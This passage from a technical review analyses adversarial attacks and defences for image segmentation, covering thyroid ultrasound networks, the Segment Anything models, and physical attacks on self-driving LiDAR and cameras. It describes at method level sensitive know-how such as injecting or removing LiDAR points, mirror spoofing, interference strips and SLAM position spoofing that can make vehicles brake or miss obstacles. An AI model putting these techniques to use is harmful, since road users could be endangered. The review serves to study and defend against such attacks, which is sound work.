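The clavicles (collarbones) are thin, so losing a strip of pixels along the outline lowers their score much more than it lowers the score for the lungs or heart. In the published examples, the unlabelled zones around the clavicles grow as the noise increases. Laousy and colleagues observe that fine boundaries, such as the rim of a skin lesion, may be less sharp after denoising. They compute the Dice score "ignoring the abstain class". If that means leaving out unlabelled pixels, the scores omit many of the pixels that determine the outline.

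### Noise aimed at the boundary of a thyroid nodule

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, measured outlines as well as overlap. They trained a U-Net to outline thyroid nodules in ultrasound images and attacked it on clips of 31 nodules. The attacker saw only the network's output masks and could try up to 500 altered images per clip, keeping the one that lowered the Dice score most.

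Ultrasound images naturally contain grainy noise called speckle. The first attack added smoothed speckle concentrated near the boundary of the predicted mask. The second disturbed the image's middle frequencies, which carry much of the tissue texture. The three defences needed no retraining:

- Denoising applied a slight blur and then replaced each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood.
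- Random preprocessing averaged the network's output over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies.
- The ensemble also used five altered copies, but gave more weight to predictions that agreed with the majority.

In the table, HD95 measures the distance in pixels between the predicted and true outlines, ignoring the 5% of outline points that are furthest off. Lower values are better.

| Attack | Defence | Dice | Precision | Recall | HD95 |
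|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 32.9 |
| None | Denoising | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 40.8 |
| Boundary noise | None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 47.6 |
| Boundary noise | Denoising | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 49.6 |
| Boundary noise | Random preprocessing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 48.3 |
| Boundary noise | Ensemble | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 49.1 |
| Frequency attack | None | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 40.9 |
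| Frequency attack | Denoising | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
| Frequency attack | Random preprocessing | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 43.7 |
| Frequency attack | Ensemble | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 43.3 |

All three defences significantly improved the Dice score against boundary noise, and denoising recovered about 36% of the loss. None helped significantly against the frequency attack. Dietrich and McShannon suggest that the attack's changes resemble normal tissue texture too closely for a simple filter to separate the two. The frequency attack also did less damage, so there was less to recover, and a small benefit would be hard to detect with 31 nodules.

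The defences showed no sign of restoring the outlines, and each left HD95 slightly higher than it was under attack alone. Even on clean images, denoising raised HD95 from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide, although the Dice score stayed at 0.76 and Dietrich and McShannon describe the loss in performance as negligible. Higher recall and lower precision suggest that the masks grew to cover more of the nodule and also more of the healthy tissue around it. HD95 varies widely between nodules, and the study gives no significance test for it, so the increases may be partly chance.

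The attacker also did not adapt to the defences. Dietrich and McShannon computed the altered images against the undefended network and then switched the defences on, which they consider realistic if a hospital adds a defence without announcing it. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks could do more damage. Adaptive attacks would be easy to test. These attacks use no gradient that a defence could hide, so the attacker would only have to send the same 500 trial images to the defended system. The certificates for X-rays would not help here even if they applied to ultrasound, because the boundary noise has an average $\ell_2$ norm of 5.9, nearly nine times the largest radius in the X-ray table.

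## Promptable segmentation with the Segment Anything models

The street-scene networks discussed so far mostly learned to outline objects from a few thousand labelled photographs. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images. SAM tolerates most ordinary corruptions well, but small adversarial perturbations still destroy its masks and those of its successor SAM 3. This suggests that fragile outlines do not come mainly from a shortage of training data.

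### How a prompt becomes a mask

SAM outlines whatever the user indicates, without naming it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, write the model as

$$\mathcal{M}=\psi\big(\phi(I),\,\varphi(P)\big).$$

The image encoder $\phi$ turns the image $I$ into features, and the prompt encoder $\varphi$ does the same for the prompt $P$, which can be a point, a box, a rough mask or a phrase. The decoder $\psi$ combines the two into a set of masks $\mathcal{M}$. SAM returns several masks because a prompt can be ambiguous. For example, a user who clicks on a car door could want the door or the whole car.

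SAM 2 extends the method to video and keeps a memory of earlier frames, which helps it follow an object. SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "red car", and outlines every matching object. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAM 3 as having a detector, which estimates whether the object is in the frame, and a tracker with the same kind of memory as SAM 2.

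In SAM and SAM 3, the image features do not depend on the prompt. An attacker who corrupts these features may therefore spoil masks for prompts the user has not yet given.

### The 2023 tests

Huang and colleagues tested the original SAM on 11,186 images from its training set, SA-1B, and on 200 street scenes from the KITTI dataset. For each image, they picked a random labelled object, prompted SAM with a random point inside it, and scored only the best of the returned masks. They applied 15 standard corruptions at five severity levels.

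On SA-1B, even the highest severity usually lowered mIoU by less than 12%, with zoom blur causing the largest drop. On KITTI, most losses were below 5%, but motion, zoom, defocus and glass blur caused larger ones. In one example image, glass blur made SAM fail to outline a window.

These averages understate the damage because mIoU here averages the object's score with the background's, and the background score hardly changes when SAM loses a small object. On KITTI, IoU for the object alone fell by more than 15% under blur, and by more than 30% for the smaller half of the objects.

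Part of SAM's drop in score under zoom blur may come from the scoring method. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, so outlines smear away from the centre. If the largest copy is 20% bigger, a point 300 pixels from the centre smears across 60 pixels. The reference mask keeps the original outline, so SAM scores lower if its mask follows the smear.

The older networks that Kamann and Rother tested degraded far more under noise than under blur. Noise degrades SAM less, perhaps partly because it assigns no classes and so cannot mislabel road as sidewalk. Its larger training set may also help, but these tests cannot separate the two explanations.

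SAM did much worse under attack. The table shows its scores after ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Budget | SA-1B, mIoU | SA-1B, object IoU | KITTI, mIoU | KITTI, object IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 78.2 | 59.7 |
| 0.5/255 | 85.1 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| 1/255 | 82.6 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 43.1 |
| 2/255 | 70.2 | 41.9 | 62.2 | 29.1 |
| 4/255 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 57.8 | 20.7 |
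| 8/255 | 60.7 | 23.5 | 57.0 | 19.1 |

Under a perturbation of 8/255 on SA-1B, SAM finds only 37% of the object's pixels. The mIoU of 61 overstates how much of the mask survives because the background still scores 98.

Comparing SAM with the ordinary network in Croce and colleagues' tests gives only weak evidence that more data made SAM harder to attack. SAM looks sturdier, since that network kept only 5% of its pixels correct at 1/255. But the attack on that network ran for 300 steps, while the attack on SAM ran for 10, and SAM also had the help of a point inside the object.

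### Retraining a small part of SAM

Adversarial training of the whole model would be expensive and could spoil its accuracy on clean images. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, instead adjust only 512 of about 94 million parameters. They rewrite the weights of the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder as

$$W=\sum_i p_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each term picks out one pattern in the layer's input and passes it on with strength $p_i$. Training changes only these strengths, so the layer can weaken patterns that carry the perturbation but cannot learn new ones.

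The training images come from a new attack. In early tests, Long and colleagues found that PGD could ruin the mask from a point prompt but leave the mask from a box prompt intact. They therefore set each channel of the image features to zero in turn to find which mattered most for both kinds of prompt, then computed perturbations that disrupt those channels.

The retrained model reportedly gains at least 15% in mIoU under various attacks and keeps most of its original performance. In the paper's opening example, which is a single picture, the attacked SAM's mask has an IoU of 0.26 with the true mask, and the retrained model's mask has 0.98. PGD lowered SAM's mIoU by 35 points in the 2023 tests on SA-1B, so a gain of 15 points would recover less than half of such a loss. The gain shows worst-case robustness only if the attacks target the retrained weights.

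*GaRA-SAM* (Lee, Gwon and colleagues, 2025) addresses ordinary image degradation. An earlier model, RobustSAM (a different system from Robust SAM), was trained on pairs of clean and degraded versions of the same picture. Cameras cannot normally capture such pairs, so its developers added the degradation with software. GaRA-SAM needs no clean version, so it can learn from real photographs taken in poor conditions.

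It leaves SAM's weights frozen and adds a correction to some layers of the image encoder:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i z_i\,b_i a_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

A small network switches the terms on or off based on each image's features. This flexibility is useful because the best number of terms, Lee and colleagues found, varied with the corruption and even from image to image.

On ACDC, the set of street scenes in bad weather, GaRA-SAM beat the previous best IoU by up to 21.3 points. On the LVIS photographs with synthetic corruptions, the largest gain was 4.3 points. The version trained on real images learned partly from BDD-100K, another set of driving scenes, which may explain part of its advantage on ACDC. Like the 2023 tests, these tests do not measure outline accuracy separately.

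### One perturbation for every prompt

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an attack on SAM 3 that uses the same perturbation, with a budget of 10/255, for every video, frame and prompt. The attacker therefore does not need to know the video or the prompt in advance.

The attack targets the detector. For each type of prompt $j$ (phrase, point or box), the detector gives a score $r_j$ for whether the object is in the frame. The attack minimises

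$$\sum_j (r_j-\tau)^2,\qquad \tau=\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx-4.6,$$

which pushes the estimated probability towards 1%. A similar term lowers the scores of individual candidate objects, and another keeps the effect similar across prompt types. To make the perturbation work with unfamiliar prompts, Zhou and colleagues tried synonyms, different points and enlarged boxes during the search, and optimised against those that SAM 3 detected most confidently. For video, they also pushed the model's memory away from its normal course.

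The perturbation was computed on 100 videos of 15 frames each from the SA-CO dataset, then tested on other datasets as well. The table gives SAM 3's mIoU.

| Prompt | Dataset | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Single images, clean | Single images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-CO | 68.5 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 0.1 |
| Point | YouTube | 85.3 | 6.3 | 74.2 | 0.1 |
| Point | MOSE | 69.1 | 8.2 | 78.9 | 0.8 |
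| Point | DAVIS | 69.7 | 7.9 | 68.2 | 0.3 |
| Box | YouTube | 88.3 | 39.6 | 88.2 | 4.2 |
| Box | MOSE | 75.2 | 25.2 | 86.5 | 8.0 |
| Box | DAVIS | 88.1 | 41.1 | 88.0 | 4.0 |

When prompted with a phrase, SAM 3 finds almost nothing under attack, so the boundary is lost entirely rather than shifted. A box prompt is more robust, presumably because it gives the model the object's location and size. More points also help. Using four points instead of one raises the average mIoU under attack on video from 7.5 to 20.6, still far below the 83.1 without the attack.

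Zhou and colleagues also tried an earlier attack, designed for SAM 2, on SAM 3. It reduced phrase-prompted video segmentation to an mIoU of 1.2, so the weakness does not depend on the new method. They tested defences that corrupt the image or remove some of the network's weights, and neither restored useful masks. They did not test an adversarially trained SAM 3.

The attack requires access to the model's weights, which are public for SAM 3, and control over every pixel. Zhou and colleagues warn that the attack may not work on SAM, SAM 2 or conventional segmentation networks, because it targets the detector's estimate of whether an object is present.

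### Boxes that people draw

The prompt can be noisy too. Developers usually test SAM with a tight box, which touches the true mask on all four sides, but users draw boxes less precisely. For *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 people, half of them on phones, to draw boxes around objects in 500 images. Each participant saw the target region for three seconds and then drew the box from memory, so nobody could trace the mask.

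On the same 50 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, the smallest SAM scored an IoU of 87 with tight boxes and 81 with users' boxes. On 50 breast ultrasound images from the BUID dataset, the scores were 67 and 61. Results for the same photograph also varied between users, typically with a standard deviation of 16 points.

To look for worse cases, Moskalenko and colleagues attacked the box's four coordinates and left the image unchanged. Starting from the tight box, they took 50 gradient steps to reduce the overlap between SAM's mask and the true one. A penalty discouraged deviations from the tight box that would be unusual for the users in their study.

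The next table combines both experiments. The user scores come from 50 images per dataset and the other columns from larger samples, so only the last three columns are directly comparable.

| Model | Images | Users' boxes (spread) | Tight box | Worst box found | Best box found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest | COCO | 81 (16) | 87 | 68 | 90 |
| SAM, largest | COCO | 85 (13) | 87 | 75 | 89 |
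| SAM 2.1, largest | COCO | 85 (13) | 88 | 60 | 90 |
| SAM, smallest | Ultrasound | 61 (10) | 78 | 56 | 81 |
| SAM, largest | Ultrasound | 63 (9) | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| SAM 2.1, largest | Ultrasound | 68 (10) | 80 | 49 | 83 |

If a mask of a 100 by 100 pixel square shrank evenly, an IoU of 87 would mean losing about 3 pixels on every side, and an IoU of 68 about 9. The actual errors are probably less regular. Moskalenko and colleagues found that boxes only one pixel apart could produce very different masks. They also found that a user's box being closer to the tight one did not reliably predict a better mask. They suspect that the models have become too specialised in the tight boxes used for training.

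A larger SAM is less sensitive to the box prompt, but the newer SAM 2.1 is more sensitive, despite scoring slightly higher with tight boxes. Training for degraded images did not help either. The smallest RobustSAM fell from 78 to 32 on COCO. The largest RobustSAM scored only 34 even with tight boxes, which is low enough to suggest a problem with the test set-up.

The worst-box scores are worse than what users normally experience, because they use the worst box found for every image. The penalty also depends only on a box's overall deviation from the tight box, so some boxes with a typical deviation may still be ones hardly anyone would draw.

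### What a Boundary IoU of 8.67% means

*Geometric Collapse* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boundary IoU of only 8.67% between SAM's outlines on clean and disturbed images. Taken at face value, this would mean the outlines almost completely disappear.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test as a side experiment in a study of networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. They took pieces of real edges, moved and rotated them, and darkened the image along them. These false edges changed the predictions of four standard depth networks 1.9 to 3.2 times as much as noise of equal strength did. The networks' depth edges also matched the true ones less well. The F-measure for Depth Anything V2, one of the four, fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

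Its average depth error fell at the same time, from 4.1 to 3.5 metres, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to smoother predictions. But errors of that size are very large for indoor rooms. The networks output inverse depth, which is larger for nearer objects. This output must be inverted to get depth, but the published procedure includes rescaling with no mention of inversion. If the inversion was left out, the improvement in depth error is meaningless. The edge scores would be less affected, because inverting depth does not move its edges.

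The researchers ran SAM without prompts on 1,449 indoor photographs, letting it outline everything it could find. The noise condition adds fine random grain, made by subtracting a blurred copy of Gaussian noise from the original. The grain is as strong as the false edges, which cover about 36% of the picture and darken it by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the covered pixels have a typical brightness of 0.4, the noise has a standard deviation of about 61 grey levels out of 255, which is severe and similar to the noise that SegCertify adds.

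Zhang and colleagues do not explain why both conditions scored 8.67%. Unrelated outlines overlap by chance, so two severe disturbances could lower the score to a similar minimum. But the two scores would rarely match to two decimal places over 1,449 images, particularly as another measure differed clearly between the conditions. The match may be a coincidence or an error in processing the results, and scores for each image would help show which. If both scores are near the minimum, the test is also weak evidence on whether false edges harm SAM more than noise does.

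The score is unusually strict. It compares outlines one pixel wide, with no tolerance, whereas Cheng and colleagues recommend a band of 2% of the image diagonal, or 16 pixels here. If every side of a square mask moves inwards by one pixel, the exact score is 0, while the score with a 16-pixel band is 0.88. If the clean and disturbed outlines have the same total length, a score of 8.67% means that about 16% of the outline pixels stayed exactly in place. The others may have moved by a single pixel or disappeared. The score also uses SAM's output on the clean image as the reference, so outlining a newly added dark stroke counts as an error even though the stroke is in the image.

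However, exact matching cannot explain the whole loss. Under noise, 68% of all pixels went from being covered by at least one mask to being covered by none, or the reverse. If the clean masks covered 80% of the picture, at most 20% of the pixels could have gained coverage, so at least 48% must have lost it.

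## Attacks on LiDAR and camera hardware

Most of the attacks described so far alter an image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker near the road can instead interfere with the measurement itself by shining light into a LiDAR sensor or disturbing a camera's electronics. A per-pixel limit such as 8/255 does not describe these attacks, because they can change a measured distance by tens of metres or make a measurement disappear.

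### Boundaries in a point cloud

A LiDAR sensor sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after a time $\Delta t$, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of

$$d=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. One nanosecond corresponds to 15 cm. The sensor also records the direction of each pulse, so every return gives one point in 3D.

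Perception software can find a boundary in these points in several ways:

- Neighbouring beams may return very different distances. If the side of a van is 15 m away and the wall behind it 40 m, the van's edge lies between the last beam that hit it and the first that missed.
- An object detector draws a 3D box around a cluster of points, and the faces of the box stand in for the outline.
- An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and marks each one as occupied or free. The edge of the free area limits where the car may drive.

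Even without an attack, the spacing of LiDAR beams limits how precisely an edge can be located. If the beams are 0.14 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a wall 50 m away are 12 cm apart, so the position of an edge there is uncertain by about 12 cm.

An attacker can add false LiDAR points or make real ones disappear. False points create edges in empty space and can hide what is behind them. Removing an object's points also removes its edges. Open sky returns no points either, so a gap in the data could mean free space or a missing object, and the result depends on how the software treats gaps.

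### False points, then missing ones

In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues published an early attack that injected false points into LiDAR data. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) traces how such attacks have grown since. A 2020 demonstration used 140 false points. By 2023, another team could inject 4,200, with false detection rates of 51% to 98% on two older detectors.

In 2023, Cao and colleagues showed that a physical attack can remove real objects from the point cloud. Takami Sato and colleagues removed vehicles by exploiting the sensor's noise filter. In 2025, Sato and colleagues studied attacks on vehicles at high speed and long distance. Attacking a sector 20 degrees wide could remove every point from a vehicle, though not on every scan, and the success rate depended on distance. A wall of 1,000 false points was enough to trigger emergency braking.

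At 20 m, a sector of 20 degrees is about 7 m wide. It can contain a whole car and the kerb beside it.

### Mirrors

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, deceived a LiDAR sensor with ordinary mirrors and no electronics. A pulse that hits a mirror can travel on to a second surface and come back the same way. The software assumes a straight path, so it puts the point behind the mirror at a distance of

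$$d_{\text{measured}}=d_{\text{sensor to mirror}}+d_{\text{mirror to surface}} .$$

If a mirror 5 m from the LiDAR reflects a pulse onto an object 7 m from the mirror, a false point appears 12 m from the LiDAR, perhaps on an empty stretch of road. A mirror can also deflect pulses that would otherwise have hit a real object.

The tests used a car running the driving software Autoware. Reflections produced a phantom object that the detector labelled as a vehicle with up to 74% confidence, and the car, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for it. In another test, a traffic cone disappeared from the point cloud and the occupancy grid marked its cell as free, which moved the edge of free space past a real obstacle. The deflected pulses had hit the ground and returned, so the data contained no suspicious gap.

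These results come from a real sensor, so they are good evidence about perception, but they are weaker evidence about accidents. Yahia and colleagues tested the car's driving decisions only with phantoms, not with the hidden cone. Collisions happened only in simulation, where a following vehicle ran into the car after it braked. On a real road, a collision would depend on how closely the other driver follows and how quickly they react.

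### Nine detectors in the ATLAS benchmark

Much of the earlier work tested detectors that are now old. ATLAS tests nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. Zhang, Panse and colleagues took 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset and made twelve altered versions of them, six with phantom vehicles and six with missing points. The resulting set of more than 460,000 point clouds therefore comes from only about 39,000 original scans. Attacks alternate with clean periods, each lasting 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds.

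The phantoms consist of 100 to 1,000 points recorded from real vehicles. They either stand still on the road or keep a constant position relative to the car. The software finds the nearest surface for each beam, so a phantom hides what is behind it and cannot show through a wall. The removal attack targets one real vehicle and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. These removal rates come from Sato and colleagues' measurements.

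The table shows six of the detectors. Accuracy is mean average precision on clean data. The phantom column is for stationary phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points. The last four columns give the share of targeted vehicles lost at each sector width.

| Detector | Scans used | Accuracy | Phantoms accepted | Lost, 10° | Lost, 20° | Lost, 40° | Lost, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 77% |
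| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 84% | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| LoGoNet, with camera | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 84% | 100% | 93% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 75% | 94% | 84% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 72% | 99% | 82% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 68% | 99% | 79% | 50% |

Wider attacks can be less effective, as the removal rate falls from 100% at 20 degrees to 90% at 60. If a car normally returns 200 points, about 20 survive the wider attack, which is often enough for a detection. However, a 60-degree sector is 23 m wide at a distance of 20 m, so the wider attack can also remove most of the returns from pedestrians and kerbs, which ATLAS does not score.

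Detectors that combine several scans lose fewer vehicles but accept more phantoms. In the table, the number of scans seems to matter more than accuracy, although Zhang, Panse and colleagues describe the difference as one between stronger and weaker detectors. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f on clean data, but it uses one scan and behaves much like the other single-scan detectors. The two versions of CenterPoint give the fairest comparison. Going from one scan to four raises the share of phantoms accepted from 32% to 45% and lowers the share of vehicles lost at 60 degrees from 77% to 59%. One likely reason is that merging four scans puts up to four times as many points on a phantom.

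Even these detectors rely mainly on the latest scan. With a 40-degree attack, CenterPoint-4f lost about 47% of the targets after one attacked scan and about 90% once all four were attacked. When the newest scan was clean, the loss fell to about 15%, although the other three still had points missing. PTT recovered just as abruptly with 31 attacked scans in its history. Giving earlier scans more weight could help a detector retain a car whose points had been removed, but would also make false detections last longer.

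Phantom objects barely change average accuracy. PTT detected half of them as real in the hardest stationary setting, yet its accuracy score stayed at 74.9. Removal attacks lower the score more, probably because they can hide other objects in the sector as well as the target. With a 30-degree sector, PTT's score fell from 74.9 to 69.6 and CenterPoint's from 65.7 to 60.0.

### Why phantoms look familiar, and what simulation leaves out

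Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute detectors' vulnerability to phantoms to a common training technique. Engineers copy the points of a vehicle from one recorded scene and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. A pasted vehicle can appear where a real scan could not have recorded it, such as behind a wall. A detector trained on these scenes may learn to accept injected points too.

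The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers added a memory module to a detector called PHiM. This reduced the share of vehicles lost at 60 degrees from 87% to 82%, but the detector also accepted a larger share of phantoms, by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. They argue that errors building up in memory could not explain the increase, which leaves the pasted vehicles as the explanation. But they did not test this directly by training a detector without pasted vehicles.

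The benchmark's removal rates count only scans in which the simulated attack worked, so a real attacker who fails on some scans would have a lower rate. The benchmark also counts a vehicle as lost if no predicted box overlaps its true box with an IoU of at least 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long, a box shifted lengthways by 0.7 m passes and one shifted by 1 m fails. Some "lost" vehicles may therefore still have a slightly misplaced box around them, and the attacked car might still brake for it.

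The drives are recordings, so the car cannot brake or steer in response. False points from a real attack may also be less tidy than copies of recorded vehicles. Zhang, Panse and colleagues acknowledge that only tests with physical attack equipment can confirm whether their ranking of detectors holds.

### Attacks on the vehicle's position

LiDAR also helps locate the vehicle. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software aligns each new scan with earlier ones to estimate how far the vehicle has moved. False points can cause errors in this alignment. The real outlines in the scan remain correct relative to the sensor, but the vehicle's estimated position on the map is wrong, so any kerb taken only from the map is misplaced relative to the vehicle.

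Scenes with many distinctive surfaces, such as city streets, used to seem fairly safe from this attack. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tested three SLAM programs in such scenes and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 m. In simulation, an older attack succeeded in 22.8% of trials and the new one in 87.2%. In indoor tests with a real sensor, the success rate was close to 100%. However, each set of 100 trials reran the software on the same recording with different random settings, so these were not 100 separate attacks.

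Errors below the 3 m threshold could still be dangerous. Nagata and colleagues cite earlier work in which an error of 0.29 m on an ordinary road, or 0.74 m on a motorway, could take a car out of its lane.

The defence compares the SLAM estimate with readings from motion sensors, which false laser points cannot affect. If the two differ too much, the vehicle ignores SLAM and estimates its position from the motion sensors alone. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the errors. Motion sensor errors accumulate, so the vehicle can rely on these sensors alone during an attack lasting seconds, but not for a whole journey.

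### Colour strips in camera images

Electromagnetic interference can disrupt a camera while it sends an image to the computer. Liao, Yan and colleagues explain in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* that the camera sends the image row by row and that interference can cause data loss. The software then assigns the wrong colours to some rows, so a strip of false colour appears across the picture.

The mix-up happens because each point on the sensor records only one colour. Rows that alternate between red and green take turns with rows that alternate between green and blue, and software fills in the missing colours from neighbouring points. If it mistakes one type of row for the other, it reads green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green. In the simulation by Liao and colleagues, the colours $(r,g,b)$ of an evenly coloured surface become approximately

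$$\Big(g,\;\tfrac{r+b}{2},\;g\Big).$$

Inside the strip, a red car door with RGB values of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) turns green, at (0.2, 0.5, 0.2). The red channel therefore jumps by 0.6, or 153 grey levels, at the strip's border. In a flat area, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8/255 can create a step of at most 16 levels. The border is also long and straight, so it looks like a strong edge even though no object ends there. The door's true outline is still in the image, but this false edge cuts across it.

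Liao and colleagues took 10,000 street photographs, added simulated strips to about three quarters of them and left the rest unaltered for comparison. They tested three networks that detect vehicles and outline the drivable area. Images in the most severe group had 13 to 20 strips. Depending on weather, scene and time of day, average precision for vehicles fell by 56% to 71% of its original value, while mIoU for the drivable area fell by 11% to 14%. On motorways, average precision fell from about 75 to 22.

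Although the drivable area had the smaller loss, its boundaries could still be unsafe. In one example, a network marked the oncoming lane as drivable.

The simulation may also understate the effect on roads. Under the formula above, a neutral grey surface does not change, because its three colour values are equal. Cameras usually balance colours after reading the sensor, so a real strip could tint grey asphalt too. Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of simulated and real strips on 100 images, but they tested object detectors, not networks that outline the road.

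### Time, shadows and a second sensor

Some newer LiDAR sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a signature to reject light from other sources. Nagata and colleagues consider this an effective defence against injected points. It would not stop attacks that use mirrors, because mirrors send back the sensor's own pulses. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, that stronger attackers can also get round such protection.

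Software can check whether an object behaves consistently over time, but a phantom that fools a detector in one scan tends to fool it again in later scans. A phantom that fools the detector in half of all scans will therefore appear in five scans in a row more often than the 3% expected if the errors were independent. Object tracking can also help the attacker. A tracker keeps reporting an object through brief gaps in detection so that a car does not vanish whenever one scan fails, and it does the same for a phantom.

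Another check uses the shadow behind an object. A real car blocks the beams that hit it, so there should be no points directly behind it. At 15 m, the rear of a car 1.9 m wide spans about 53 of the horizontal directions that Waymo's sensor measures. If 20 rows of beams cross the car, it blocks about 1,060 beams. A phantom of 150 points leaves more than 900 beams to hit whatever is behind it, which shows that it is fake. A phantom of 1,000 points leaves almost none, so it could pass the check. A mirror presumably would too, since no beam gets through it to the background.

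The check works less well for missing points. A hole in the point cloud with nothing in front of it is suspicious, but harmless surfaces can also cause one by failing to return a pulse. In the mirror test, the missing cone left no hole.

A second sensor provides independent evidence. If an attack removes a car from the LiDAR data, the car still appears in the camera image. But the system needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Braking whenever either sensor detects an obstacle means a phantom in one sensor's data is enough to stop the vehicle, while braking only when both detect it means that hiding an obstacle from one sensor is enough to cause a collision.

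Fusion fails when one sensor dominates the result. LoGoNet combines camera images with LiDAR, but in ATLAS it lost every target in the 20-degree attack and detected slightly more phantoms than CenterPoint, which uses no camera, even though the images were intact. LoGoNet uses images to add detail to what it finds in the LiDAR data, so it has little to work with when the LiDAR points are missing. It also does not check whether the two sensors agree. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that alters only the LiDAR data but places false points so that they dominate the fused result.

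Yahia and colleagues tested a thermal camera as a defense against their mirror attacks. The phantom had no heat of its own, and the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle against the warm road. They note that thermal detection becomes less reliable on hot days, when objects and background have similar temperatures. A parked car that has cooled to the temperature of the road could also look like a phantom.

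### From a perception error to the brakes

A false or missing object matters only if it changes how the car drives. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the error usually has to dominate any sensor fusion, last for several scans and lie close enough to the car's path to affect its plan. A phantom less than 5 m away would trigger hard braking, but modern sensors make one difficult to create. A moving phantom farther away can have the same effect if the software predicts that it will cross the car's path.

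Nobody yet knows how often perception errors get this far. The analysis is qualitative, and only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined had been tested with sensor fusion. Success rates such as those in ATLAS measure the detector alone, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks would cause dangerous braking or collisions. The Autoware car that stopped for a reflection shows that a perception error can make a car brake, at least at walking pace and in a system that relied on its LiDAR.

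### LiDAR in fog and rain

Bad weather also causes false and missing points. Droplets in the air reflect some of the light early, which creates false points close to the sensor. They also weaken the pulse on its way out and back, so distant outlines disappear first. If fog removes 4% of the light per metre, 44% survives the round trip to a surface 10 m away, but less than 2% survives the round trip to one 50 m away.

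Yahia and colleagues list wet roads among mirror-like surfaces. A pulse that bounces off a wet road and hits a car puts a false point below the road surface, where software can easily reject it. Returns from scattered droplets are also less likely than an attacker's points to form the shape of a vehicle. But a filter that deletes isolated points may also delete the few returns from a thin pole.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that fog, heavy rain and snow also weaken attacks on the sensor. Benchmarks such as Waymo-C test detectors in simulated bad weather and with missing beams, but random losses are a poor test of how a detector handles an attack that removes one chosen car from the sensor data.

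### Certificates and missing points

An $\ell_2$ certificate such as the one Fischer and colleagues computed for aircraft parts covers only small movements of the existing points. It does not apply to adding or deleting points, because either one changes the number of inputs.

A certificate for missing points would need to measure an attack by the number of points it deletes. One approach is to classify many small random subsets of the point cloud and take a vote. If each subset contains 16 of 2,000 points and an attacker deletes 20, about 85% of the original subsets contain none of the deleted points, so the winning label stays the same if its majority was large enough.

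This works only if the attacker leaves most of the evidence in place. With a 20-degree sector, the removal attack deletes every point on the target. The point cloud is then the same whether or not a car is in that sector, so no method that uses this scan alone can tell if one is there. The car's outline has to come from earlier scans or another sensor.
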